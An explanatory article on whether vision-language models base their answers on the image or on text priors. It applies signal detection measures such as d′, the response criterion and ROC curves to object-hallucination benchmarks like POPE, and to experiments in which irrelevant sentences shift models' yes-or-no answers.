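# Do vision-language models report what they perceive or what text statistics predict?

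## How a vision-language model answers a question about an image

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. A user supplies a photograph and a question, and the model replies in words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all accept images. A model can often produce a plausible reply from the question and general knowledge alone, and the wording rarely shows whether it used the photograph.

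In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to side views of well-known animals, producing pictures such as a dog with five legs. They then asked five models, "How many legs does this animal have?" The models almost always gave the animal's usual number.

An answer of "four" to such a picture has at least three possible causes. The model may have failed to see the extra leg because the part that processes the image blurred it into its neighbour. The model may have registered all five legs and still answered "four" because a strong expectation about dogs outweighed the picture. Or the picture may have had no effect, and the answer would have been the same with a photograph of a bicycle or no photograph. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, call it a perception failure when the evidence is degraded before the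 model forms an answer, and a utilization failure when the evidence reaches the language model but the model does not use it reliably. The standard remedy, they note, is a better or additional vision component, and that helps only when the model failed to see the leg.

### From pixels to words

Most current models have three parts, a design that *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes as typical. The first part, the vision encoder, is a neural network that cuts the image into small square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch and, to some extent, its surroundings. A 224-by-224-pixel image with 14-by-14-pixel patches yields a 16-by-16 grid, or 256 vectors. Developers usually use an encoder already trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP or SigLIP.

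A smaller network, the projector, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for text. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. The projector outputs vectors of the same length, so engineers call them visual tokens. In the open Qwen3-VL models, the projector also merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). That would turn the grid of 256 into 64 visual tokens.

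The language model processes the visual tokens and the question's tokens together as one sequence. Its layers use attention, an operation that lets each position draw information from earlier positions and gives each of them a weight. The position that will produce the answer can therefore draw on the patches that show the legs, on the word "legs", or on both. Training shapes these weights, and the architecture sets no minimum share for the image.

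After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position, h, by a matrix W that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(next token | image, text so far) = softmax(W h)

The model picks a likely token, adds it to the row and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. For the dog, "four" might get a probability of 0.75 and "five" 0.25. Each token's single probability combines what the picture shows with what is usually true of dogs, and the output doesn't list the two separately.

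The vision encoder can be much smaller than the language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 31-billion-parameter model whose vision encoder has 550 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). A setting caps each image at between 70 and 1,120 visual tokens. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. It cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and sends each one into the language model through a single matrix multiplication. Kimi K3 has an encoder that its developers trained from scratch together with the language model.

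*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs using the same data and the same total amount of computation. Encoders trained from scratch did as well as pretrained ones. Models without an encoder did worse on questions about images, even when their language model was enlarged by the encoder's number of parameters. The design therefore affects how well a model answers questions about images, but each design still produces a single set of next-token probabilities.

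### Why the language part can answer by itself

Text contains a lot of information about how things look, such as that chickens have two legs and that the flag of the United States has 50 stars. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) found that language models learn about the visual world from text alone, and that part of what they learn, a general ability to reason, carries over to visual tasks once developers add a vision component.

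The usual order of training builds on that head start. Qwen3-VL began as Qwen3, an existing language model. Such models have typically already been trained on trillions of tokens of text. Its developers first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of mostly image-text data. Then they trained all parts together on roughly a trillion tokens, some of them plain text. Even when Brown and colleagues trained everything from scratch, they used 70% text-only and 30% image-text data, because that mix gave the best visual understanding in their trials.

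Longer training on text alone also seems to make a model rely less on the image. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports five training runs that started from language models trained on between zero and 800 billion tokens of text. All five models were then trained on the same additional 200 billion tokens, half language and half vision. The longer the text-only phase, the smaller the share of attention the finished model placed on the image when writing a caption. The paper calls this "vision laziness". Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses, but activity in the vision-specific layers also fell as the text-only phase got longer.

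Part of the explanation is that training rewards a model for correctly predicting the next word of a caption or an answer, whatever the prediction is based on. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) measured the effect of this in small models without an encoder. On images of documents, one model's loss (its average prediction error, measured in nats) fell from 2.35 to 1.52 during training. Yet replacing the document with a plain grey image never raised the loss by more than 0.11, so almost all of the improvement came from predicting language better.

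The same language model did learn to use the documents once it was given a pretrained encoder, and the real image then cut the loss by 47%. Public encoder-free models at full scale also learned to use them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training loss can fall without a model learning to use images, but it gives little reason to think that models in everyday use ignore them.

### Text prior and visual evidence

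A perceptual report is a model's claim about what an image shows. "The dog in this picture has four legs" is a perceptual report, unlike "Dogs usually have four legs," which is about dogs in general. The answer "four" is also a perceptual report if the question was how many legs the dog in the picture has.

Two probabilities lie behind such a report. The text prior is the probability the model gives an answer from the question and its general knowledge, with no image:

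P(answer | question)

With the image in place, the model computes instead

P(answer | question, image)

Visual evidence is the change in the model's support for an answer that the image itself produces. It is convenient to measure it in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, because on that scale prior and evidence simply add. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, derive the relation from Bayes' rule:

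log-odds with the image = log-odds from the question alone + log Bayes factor of the image

The Bayes factor says how much more probable this image would be if one answer were right than if the other were.

An image can greatly change the probabilities of a model's possible answers without changing which one is likeliest. For the dog, suppose the only candidates are "four" and "five", and the question alone gives "four" a probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. If the image favours "five" by 33 to 1, the odds for "four" drop to 3 to 1, and "four" is still the likelier answer, at 75%. If the image instead favours "five" by 891 to 1, "five" becomes the likelier answer, at 90%.

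Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, score models on this basis by subtracting the log-odds of the correct answer without the image from the log-odds with it. In the example above, the image would score the natural logarithm of 33, about 3.5, even though it failed to change the answer. An image with no effect would score zero. The calculation needs the model's token probabilities, so Ma and colleagues could apply it to open models but not to GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

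Text priors differ between models. When Ma and colleagues put their questions to different models without the images, agreement between models fell below 80%. A tester who assumes that every model's text-only answer is "four" will sometimes be wrong, and has to check each model separately. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) scores the strength of the prior as the probability of the model's text-only answer divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of the correct answer. For the invented dog, the score is 0.99.

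### A working sense of "perceive"

Here, a model "perceives" a feature of an image if information about that feature is inside the model and can change its answer. Storing the information is not enough, since a memory card can store every pixel of a photo of a dog but can't answer questions about it. The word "perceive" also suggests experience, but the tests in this field do not depend on whether models have any.

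Researchers can test separately whether image information is present in the language model and whether it has any influence there. Li and colleagues tested for presence by redrawing pictures from the language model's internal image tokens, and the extra legs in the original pictures usually reappeared. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) tested for influence and identified a layer in each model where the image starts to change the internal states substantially.

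Because the definition says "can," a model may perceive the fifth leg even when expectation outweighs that information and the model answers "four." It does perceive the leg if the same information would decide the answer given a differently worded question or a weaker expectation.

### Three questions about a report

People arguing over whether a model "really sees" tend to mix up three questions: whether its report is true, whether the report depends on the image, and whether the report claims a basis it lacks. The answers vary independently, as a few possible reports about dogs show.

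| Picture | Report and its origin | True? | Depends on the image? | Claims a basis it lacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | "I can see four legs", from the text prior alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Five-legged dog | "I can see six legs", from mistaking the tail for a leg | No | Yes | No |
| Five-legged dog | "Dogs have four legs, so probably four", from the text prior alone | No | No | No |
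| Five-legged dog | "I can see five legs", from the image | Yes | Yes | No |
| Five-legged dog | "Five: I zoomed in and counted each paw", from the image but with no zooming or counting | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An accuracy score measures only whether a report is true. It therefore counts the lucky guess "I can see four legs" as correct and the mistaken report of a tail as wrong, even though only the report of the tail was based on the picture.

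A model's answer can depend on some parts of an image and not others. Suppose a model is shown a picture of a three-legged chicken, asked how many legs the animal has, and answers "two". It would have answered "four" for a picture of a dog, so its answer depends on the image. But it doesn't depend on the legs in the picture, because the model used the image only to identify the species and took the number of legs from general knowledge. Comparing its answers with and without the image would show that the image affects the answer, but only a comparison with an edited picture of the same bird, with one leg more or fewer, would isolate the effect of the legs.

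In a longer answer, the model relies more on the image for some words and more on text statistics for others. In "a brown dog stands on the grass on its four legs", the word "brown" may depend almost entirely on the image and "four" hardly at all. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) measures this by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without the image at each word. The larger the difference, the more the model relied on the image for that word.

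### When relying on expectation is reasonable

A model can reasonably use a text prior. If the photograph is dark and the dog stands half behind a fence, "four" is the best available answer, and a model that ignored what it had learned about dogs would do worse. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz described human perception as inference guided by prior beliefs. Later experiments, reviewed by Barua and colleagues, found that people who receive conflicting information from two senses weight each by its reliability, often close to the statistically optimal weighting. Knowledge from text also helps models with images. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, adding plain text to a fixed amount of vision data raised scores on every group of visual questions.

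In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested how much text and images each contribute to a model's answer. They gave six vision-language models conflicting text and images and varied how reliable each was. The models gave a source more weight as it became more reliable, but they adjusted at only 11 to 82% of the rate of an ideal observer, and many answers simply copied the text.

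A model can give visual evidence more weight than text and still copy its answer from the text. Barua and colleagues gave four small models an image and a written passage that supported different answers. Qwen3.5-4B put more weight on visual evidence than on the passage, but on pictures of real-world scenes it still tended to follow the passage, because the passage stated its answer outright and so supplied much stronger evidence. The other three models gave the prior from the question alone close to the full weight that Bayes' rule prescribes, while Qwen3.5-4B gave it roughly half to two-thirds of that weight.

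How much a model should rely on expectation also depends on the question. Ma and colleagues show a picture in which a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the leading models they tried gave the correct sum, 114, instead of the 110 on the page.

A listener who asks about a dog in a picture already knows that dogs have four legs and wants to learn something more from the image. If the model answers "four" because of its text prior, the listener may mistake a common expectation for confirmation from the image. Someone who was 99% sure beforehand, and who treats the answer as independent evidence, becomes even surer by counting the same expectation twice. The listener can't tell from "The dog has four legs" whether the answer came from the image. "Dogs normally have four legs, but I can't make out this one's clearly" would prevent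 the mistake.

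## Sensitivity and response bias in yes-or-no answers

Suppose a user asks a model whether there is a chair in a photograph of a kitchen, and the model wrongly says yes. Part of the image may have looked enough like a chair to mislead it, or the model may say yes to nearly every question of this kind, with hardly any evidence. Accuracy alone doesn't show which problem a model has, and a model that always says yes will score well if most of the questions are about objects that are present.

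Signal detection theory measures sensitivity and response bias separately. Sensitivity is how well an observer's answers separate cases where something is present from cases where it is absent. The criterion, which determines response bias, is how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes. The theory goes back to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the same stimulus produces a slightly different sensation each time. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, statisticians and psychologists developed its modern form in the early 1950s. Doctors now use it to evaluate diagnostic tests, and engineers use it to evaluate classifiers.

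### Evidence and threshold

Signal detection theory treats the evidence for "yes" as a single number that varies from one question to the next. If the question is whether an image shows a chair, the evidence is stronger when the chair is in full view than when it is half hidden behind a table, and a stool can provide some evidence even when there is no chair. Across many questions, the evidence forms one bell curve for absent objects and another, centred on a higher value, for present objects. The two curves overlap. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

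A hit is a yes answer when the object is present, and a false alarm is a yes answer when it is absent. The hit rate, H, is the share of questions about present objects that the model answers yes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the same share for absent objects.

To get from these rates to sensitivity and criterion, assume for now that both curves have the same width, and use that width (the standard deviation) as the unit. Put the centre of the "absent" curve at 0, the centre of the "present" curve at d′, and the threshold at k. Then

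H = Φ(d′ − k) and F = Φ(−k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The inverse of Φ, written z, turns a rate back into a distance, so z(H) = d′ − k and z(F) = −k. The difference between them is the distance between the curves. Their average, with its sign reversed, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = k − d′/2

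If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and a "yes" carries no information. A negative c means a bias towards "yes", and a positive c means a bias towards "no".

The encyclopedia compares two people taking a face memory test. The first says "old" to 84% of the faces from an earlier list and 16% of new faces. The second says "old" to 98% of the earlier faces and 50% of the new ones. Their accuracies are 84% and 74%, but both have a sensitivity (d′) of about 2. The difference is in response bias (c), which is 0 for the first person and about −1 for the second.

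The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of questions about present and absent objects. An observer who says yes to all 25 present objects then gets a hit rate of 25.5/26, or 0.98, instead of 1. The corrected value depends partly on how many questions the tester asked, so very large values of d′ or c deserve little weight.

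### The ROC curve and the best threshold

An observer who becomes more willing to say yes has more hits and more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for saying yes moves from very strict to very lax. When sensitivity (d′) is zero, the curve is a straight diagonal line. As d′ increases, the curve bows towards the corner where the observer says yes to every object that is present and to none that are absent.

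The area under the ROC curve summarises sensitivity in one number that doesn't depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen present object produces more evidence than a randomly chosen absent one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If the evidence for present and absent objects follows normal distributions of equal width, the area is Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.92 when d′ is 2.

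The best threshold depends on how often the object is there and on what each kind of mistake costs. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, an observer should say yes when the evidence favours presence by more than

β = [P(absent) / P(present)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

For curves of equal width, the best criterion is therefore c = ln β / d′. For an observer with a d′ of 2, the best c is 0 if objects are present half the time and both mistakes are equally bad. If objects are present only 10% of the time, β is 9 and the best c is 1.1. For a blind pedestrian who asks whether a car is coming, a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad and cars are coming half the time, the best c is −1.5, so a bias towards yes can be the right policy.

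### Asking about objects that aren't there

The standard test of this kind for vision-language models is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). Li, Du and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* to measure how often models report objects that an image doesn't contain. Researchers had previously counted such objects in captions, but the count depended heavily on the instruction. For LLaVA, an early open model, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when the request changed from a short caption to a brief description.

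POPE uses questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The original version has 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which people have labelled the objects. Each photograph comes with six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three variants, which differ in how the testers choose the absent objects:

- Random: any labelled type of object that the photograph lacks.
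- Popular: the objects that appear most often in the collection as a whole.
- Adversarial: the objects that most often appear together with what is in the photograph, such as a keyboard when there is a laptop.

The popular and adversarial variants are based on a pattern in the captions. Roughly half of the objects that models wrongly included were among the ten most common in the collection.

In 2023, some models answered yes to nearly every question. MultiModal-GPT did so for every question in the popular and adversarial variants. It was right about all 1,500 present objects and wrong about all 1,500 absent ones, for an accuracy of 50%. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate were equal, so d′ is zero. With the log-linear correction, c is about −3.4.

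LLaVA almost always answered yes. In the random variant, it did so 95% of the time and had an accuracy of 54%. Based on the published rates, it said no to about 136 absent objects and only 3 present ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. This estimate is rough because it rests on three misses, but LLaVA clearly separated some present objects from absent ones, which is hard to see from its accuracy alone.

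POPE's main score, F1, can also obscure response bias. F1 combines the hit rate with the share of yes answers that are right, and a model that always says yes to a balanced set scores 66.7 out of 100. LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 under four wordings of the question, which Li and colleagues took as a sign of POPE's stability. But any wording that led the model to say yes nearly every time would have produced about the same score.

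Vision-language models no longer show an extreme bias toward answering "yes" on POPE. The four models in a 2026 experiment described below said "yes" to 41% to 50% of its questions, and "yes" is the correct answer to about half of them.

The results for InstructBLIP, the best model in the 2023 comparison, show how the choice of absent objects affects its answers. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy, hit rate and share of yes answers.

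| Absent objects | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7% | 93.9% | 16.5% | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| Popular | 81.4% | 93.9% | 31.2% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Adversarial | 74.4% | 93.3% | 44.6% | 1.6 | −0.7 |

The hit rate hardly changes, while false alarms nearly triple. InstructBLIP often said yes to an object that would have fitted the scene.

That pattern also means that a positive d′ doesn't by itself show that a model used the image. In the random variant, the present objects are mostly common, while the absent ones come from all 80 MSCOCO object types. Someone who never looked at the pictures could say yes to "person" and no to "toaster" and get a d′ above zero. A text prior that was the same for every question would only shift the criterion, but one that varies between questions can raise d′ when likely objects tend to be present and lower it when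 the tester picks likely objects that are absent. The popular and adversarial variants remove much of the guesser's advantage, but not necessarily all of it.

### A sentence that has nothing to do with the picture

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, tested whether unrelated text changes a model's answers about an image. They took random sentences, averaging about 21 words, from Wikipedia articles and used a separate image-text model to discard any that resembled the image. They placed one of the remaining sentences after each question, and in one condition they introduced it with "The following caption is possibly related to the image".

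The added sentence lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, by 8.4 points on POPE. The hit and false-alarm rates indicate that the model had not become worse at recognising objects, although the drop in accuracy alone might suggest that it had.

| Qwen2-VL-7B on POPE | Question only | With a "possibly related" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.3% | 79.9% |
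| Share of yes answers | 43.1% | 31.5% |
| Hit rate | 81.1% | 61.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| d′ | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| c | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Wang and colleagues report accuracy, the share of yes answers and the hit rate, which they call "recall". The false-alarm rate can be calculated from these, because their version of POPE has 4,500 questions about present objects and 4,410 about absent ones. Without the added sentence, the model answered yes to 43.1% of the 8,910 questions, or about 3,840, of which about 3,650 were hits and 190 were false alarms. With the added sentence, it lost 891 hits and avoided roughly 140 false alarms. That is a net increase of about 750 errors, which accounts for the whole 8.4-point loss in accuracy.

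On these figures, the model distinguished present from absent objects as well as before but was less likely to answer yes. It was already biased towards no, and the sentence moved its criterion further from zero, the best value for a balanced test. An observer with a d′ of 2.6 and no bias towards either answer would have scored about 90%.

When a rate is close to zero, small changes in it can shift the estimate of d′ considerably. If exactly half of the correct answers in POPE are assumed to be yes, the false-alarm rates are 5.1% and 1.7%, and d′ appears to fall from 2.5 to 2.4. The rise in c is large under either assumption.

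The same kind of shift can raise accuracy on a test with a different mix of answers. On AMBER, another set of questions about image content, two-thirds of the right answers are "no". When Wang and colleagues added an unrelated sentence without the introduction, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 87.4%. Its d′ stayed at about 2.2, while c rose from 0.2 to 0.3, close to the value that maximizes accuracy for that mix.

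The POPE example is the largest effect among the four models on that test. For the other three, the share of yes answers fell by between 0.6 and 3.6 points. Sensitivity can also fall. On MME, a broader test that includes counting, reading and common-sense questions, the introduced sentence cut Qwen2-VL-7B's d′ from 2.3 to 1.5 while c rose from −0.1 to 1.6.

Much of the effect may also come from the introduction rather than the irrelevant sentence. The introduction alone changed 13.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on POPE, and adding the sentence raised this to 16.5%.

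### A whole ROC curve from one run

A person's yes-or-no answers give a single point on the ROC curve. To find more points, experimenters ask for confidence ratings or repeat the test with instructions to be more or less cautious. With a model whose token probabilities are available, one run is enough. For each question the tester records the decision margin:

m = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A margin above zero means the model is more likely to answer yes than no. The tester can then count the hits and false alarms at any other threshold, say 1 or −2, without running the model again. Moving the threshold from the highest margin to the lowest traces the whole curve.

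Wang and colleagues compared each question's margin with and without the added sentence. They found that the new margin was roughly a straight-line function of the old one:

new margin ≈ a·m + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, with the "possibly related" introduction, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05, and the line accounted for 90% of the variation in the new margins. For the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, a was 0.56 and b was −1.58, and the line accounted for 86%. With a more neutral introduction, LLaVA's a was 0.71 and its b was −1.24.

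With LLaVA's first pair of values, the added sentence shrinks every margin by 45% and then lowers it by 1.05, so an original margin of 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9, becomes zero. It turns a yes into a no wherever the model had favoured yes by less than about 6.6 to 1. It changed 42% of the answers in the third of questions with the smallest original margins, compared with 0.1% in the third with the largest.

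Eight invented questions show what such a change does to sensitivity. Each new margin is 0.55 times the old one, minus 1.05.

| Object | Old margin | Old answer | New margin | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 4.0 | Yes | 1.15 | Yes |
| Present | 2.5 | Yes | 0.33 | Yes |
| Present | 1.0 | Yes | −0.50 | No |
| Present | −0.5 | No | −1.33 | No |
| Absent | −0.2 | No | −1.16 | No |
| Absent | −1.0 | No | −1.60 | No |
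| Absent | −2.0 | No | −2.15 | No |
| Absent | −3.5 | No | −2.98 | No |

Accuracy falls from seven right answers to six, but the order of the margins does not change. The present object has the higher margin in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a present and an absent object, so the area under the ROC curve is 15/16 both before and after.

This holds for any exact relation of this form in which a is positive. An old margin exceeds a threshold t exactly when the new margin exceeds a·t + b. Every earlier combination of hits and false alarms can therefore still be reached at a different threshold, and the ROC curve is unchanged. The model still switches from no to yes at zero, so it moves to another point on that curve.

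Only scatter around the line can reduce sensitivity, by moving an absent object above a present one that used to rank higher. The same amount of scatter does more damage when a is small, because the margins are closer together. This fits the result on MME, where the line accounted for just 42% of the variation in Qwen2-VL-7B's margins and d′ fell.

If the information is still there, reversing the formula should recover the old answers. Wang and colleagues estimated a and b on some of the questions and applied the reversed formula to the rest. LLaVA's accuracy on POPE, which had dropped from 86.1% to 78.0%, recovered to 84.6%. The values of a and b estimated on POPE also worked on MME, where accuracy had dropped from 78.7% to 68.5% and recovered to 76.6%. For yes-or-no answers, adding back a constant works almost as well as the full formula, because the answer depends only on which side of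 the threshold the margin falls.

The exact numbers for LLaVA are somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives the model's accuracy on POPE with a "possibly related" sentence as 85.2% in its main comparison and 78.2% in a later one. However, the straight-line pattern appears across all four models and several kinds of test.

### When the curves have different widths

The formula for d′ assumes that evidence varies equally for present and absent objects, which is often wrong for detection tasks. A chair can fill the frame or have only one leg visible behind a table, so the evidence for present objects tends to vary more.

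If the "present" curve has its centre at μ and a width of σ, and the "absent" curve still has a width of 1, the usual calculation yields

z(H) − z(F) = μ/σ + k(1 − 1/σ)

The result now depends on the threshold k. Take μ = 2 and σ = 1.5. With a lax threshold of 0.5, the calculated d′ is 1.5. With a strict threshold of 2, it is 2.0, although the evidence is exactly the same. A measure called dₐ avoids this by dividing μ by an average of the two widths:

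dₐ = μ / √[(1 + σ²)/2]

Here it is about 1.6 at any threshold.

In *Don't use d′ for visual detection*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) compared the two measures in eleven human datasets. The usual d′ consistently overstated how well people detected things, and a cautious criterion could inflate it further.

In the POPE example, Qwen2-VL-7B became more cautious while d′ stayed at 2.6, but d′ assumes that the evidence is equally spread out for present and absent objects. If the spread were 1.25 times as large for present objects, the same hit and false-alarm rates would imply that dₐ fell from about 2.5 to 2.3. A constant d′ could therefore miss a small loss of sensitivity. Computing the area under the ROC curve from the margins would show whether sensitivity fell, without any assumption about the spreads.

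### Is it the same animal?

Sensitivity can also be negative. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced Bio-VQA, a collection of 1.86 million questions about living things. In one part, a model receives two photographs side by side and must answer whether they show the same individual animal. The photographs come from catalogues of whale sharks, belugas, hyenas, leopards and zebras, and half the pairs show the same individual. Rayeed and colleagues tested 18 open models and calculated d′ and c with the log-linear correction.

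The test uses three sets of photograph pairs, built with a separate image model that identified which photographs look alike. In the easy set, photographs of the same animal are near-duplicates and different animals look nothing alike. In the random set, pairs were selected regardless of appearance. In the hard set, two photographs of the same animal look as different as possible. Two different animals look as similar as possible, with matching pose, lighting and background, so only the stripes or spots identify the individual.

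On the zebras, the models' average d′ was 1.35 for easy pairs and 0.39 for random ones. On hard pairs across all the catalogues, 17 of the 18 models had a negative d′, ranging from −0.09 to −0.93. With no bias toward either answer, a model with a d′ of −0.93 would call 32% of matching pairs and 68% of non-matching pairs "the same".

A bias towards yes can't push sensitivity below chance, because it raises hits and false alarms alike. For language models that judge texts, Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that sensitivity below chance means the evidence behind the answers points in the wrong direction. With the animals, the models probably went by overall resemblance, so their answers depended on the images but on the wrong features. MegaDescriptor, a system built to re-identify animals, also fell below chance on hard zebra pairs. Rayeed and colleagues selected these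 pairs so that resemblance would mislead, which makes the result weak evidence of how often models would go wrong on ordinary pairs.

The random pairs show why it helps to report d′ next to accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a d′ of 0.66 and an accuracy of 55.9%. The much larger InternVL3.5-30B had a lower d′, 0.57, but a higher accuracy, 61.2%. With no response bias, the smaller model's d′ would have given an accuracy of about 63%, so bias probably lowered its accuracy by about 7 points. Seventeen of the 18 models had a negative c, which indicates a bias toward yes, and c became more negative as the pairs got harder. This bias is still common in this task, although it has vanished from POPE.

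### The criterion depends on the model and the prompt

Experiments with text alone suggest that a model's criterion for answering "yes" is only partly fixed, so a tester could not fully correct for it after measuring it once.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open language models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule computed how much the tool would help or harm, so the evidence was on the same scale for every model. Among models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the researchers could determine the criterion, or how much evidence a model needed before saying yes, well for 21. Eighteen of these were too reluctant to say yes, and nearly all of the models the researchers retested stayed reluctant under five other wordings.

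So far, this leaning looks like a lasting trait of each model. Size doesn't determine it, since two 24-billion-parameter versions of Mistral-Small fell on opposite sides of neutral. But a model's criterion (c) on these questions was almost unrelated to its criterion on three of four other tests of when a model should act, and the correlation on the fourth depended on three models. A model's leaning therefore seems to hold across different wordings but not across tasks.

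The prompt can also shift response bias directly. Laubrock had six language models judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and told them what share of the texts were AI-written. If that share rises from 50% to 90%, an ideal observer adds ln 9, or 2.2, to the log-odds of "AI" for every text. The models shifted too little before they were trained as assistants, and most shifted too much afterward. With images, the position of a sentence in the prompt also matters. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a "possibly related" sentence changed 16.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers when placed after the question and 3.7% when placed before it.

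A value of c therefore describes a model together with a set of questions and a way of asking them.

### Biased perception or biased answers

Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) showed in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that a change in c can reflect a change in perception. Researchers often attribute a change in c to how the observer chooses to answer, and treat only a change in d′ as a change in perception. The paper's example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards.

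In the simulation, observers had to call lines of 5 and 7 centimetres short or long. The tails on a line lengthened or shortened its perceived length by 13%, and each observer said "long" whenever the perceived length exceeded 6 centimetres. That threshold never changed, so the bias was purely perceptual, yet the tails had a large effect on the bias measure c and none on the sensitivity measure d′.

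The value of c is the threshold minus the midpoint between the two curves, so raising all the evidence by some amount has the same effect on hits and false alarms as lowering the threshold by that amount. Something similar happened with InstructBLIP on POPE, where c went from −0.3 with random absent objects to −0.7 with adversarial ones. A question doesn't indicate which variant it belongs to, so the model can't have switched to a laxer threshold. The adversarial objects produced more evidence for "yes", which moved the midpoint.

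For the same reason, the higher c of Qwen2-VL-7B has two possible explanations. The added sentence may have weakened the evidence for every object, or it may have made the word "No" more likely regardless of the evidence. Decision margins don't distinguish between these explanations, since a drop of 1.05 in every margin is consistent with both.

Changing the answer words can help show whether the effect comes from weaker evidence or from the words themselves. If the evidence for a chair is weaker, a model should be less inclined to say that there is one, whichever words it uses. Wang and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B. With "Yes" and "No" as the options, a "possibly related" sentence cut the share of positive answers on POPE from 47% to 27%. With "True" and "False", it raised the share from 44% to 87%. The criterion c rose from about 0.15 to 1.1 with "Yes" and "No" and fell from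 about 0.3 to −1.4 with "True" and "False". A general weakening of the evidence can't explain a shift that changes direction with the answer words, so much of the effect on this model must come from the words themselves. They ran the check only on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the cause in Qwen2-VL-7B remains unclear.

Reversing the question works similarly. Dong and colleagues also asked, "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" became the answer in favour of acting. A preference for the word "no" shifts the measured criterion in opposite directions under the two wordings, while requiring more evidence before acting shifts it in the same direction. Half the sum of the two criteria gives the evidence requirement, and half the difference gives the word preference. Of 16 models, four had a strong preference for "no" and an almost neutral evidence requirement. The other twelve were still reluctant to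 act after the word preference was removed. The same method would work for pictures, with questions such as "Is this kitchen free of chairs?"

A tester can also avoid yes-or-no questions by showing a model two pictures and asking which one contains a chair. A bias towards yes doesn't affect the answer, so this gives a cleaner measure of sensitivity, but it can't reveal a perceptual bias that affects both pictures equally.

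Free descriptions also avoid the answer words, but other factors influence them. When Wang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe images in detail, giving it a "possibly related" sentence cut the share of descriptions with invented objects from 33% to 10%. The descriptions also covered fewer of the objects that were there, 39% instead of 49%. Both drops may reflect a stricter criterion, but the descriptions also shrank to less than a quarter of their former length, which left less room for objects of either kind. The model may have shortened them to imitate the short "caption" it had just read.

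In this experiment, the models received the image first, then the question, then the added sentence. Each position in these models draws only on earlier ones, so the vectors at the image's positions are identical with and without the sentence. The sentence therefore left the stored image information intact and can only have affected what later positions drew from it, or how strongly they favoured one answer word.

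## How much can be answered without the image

The simplest way to measure how much a model relies on text is to give it the test questions without the images. The resulting score is its blind baseline. Random guessing averages 50% on yes-or-no questions and 20% on questions with five options. Any score above that comes from the wording of the question, the answer options, general knowledge or a memory of the test itself.

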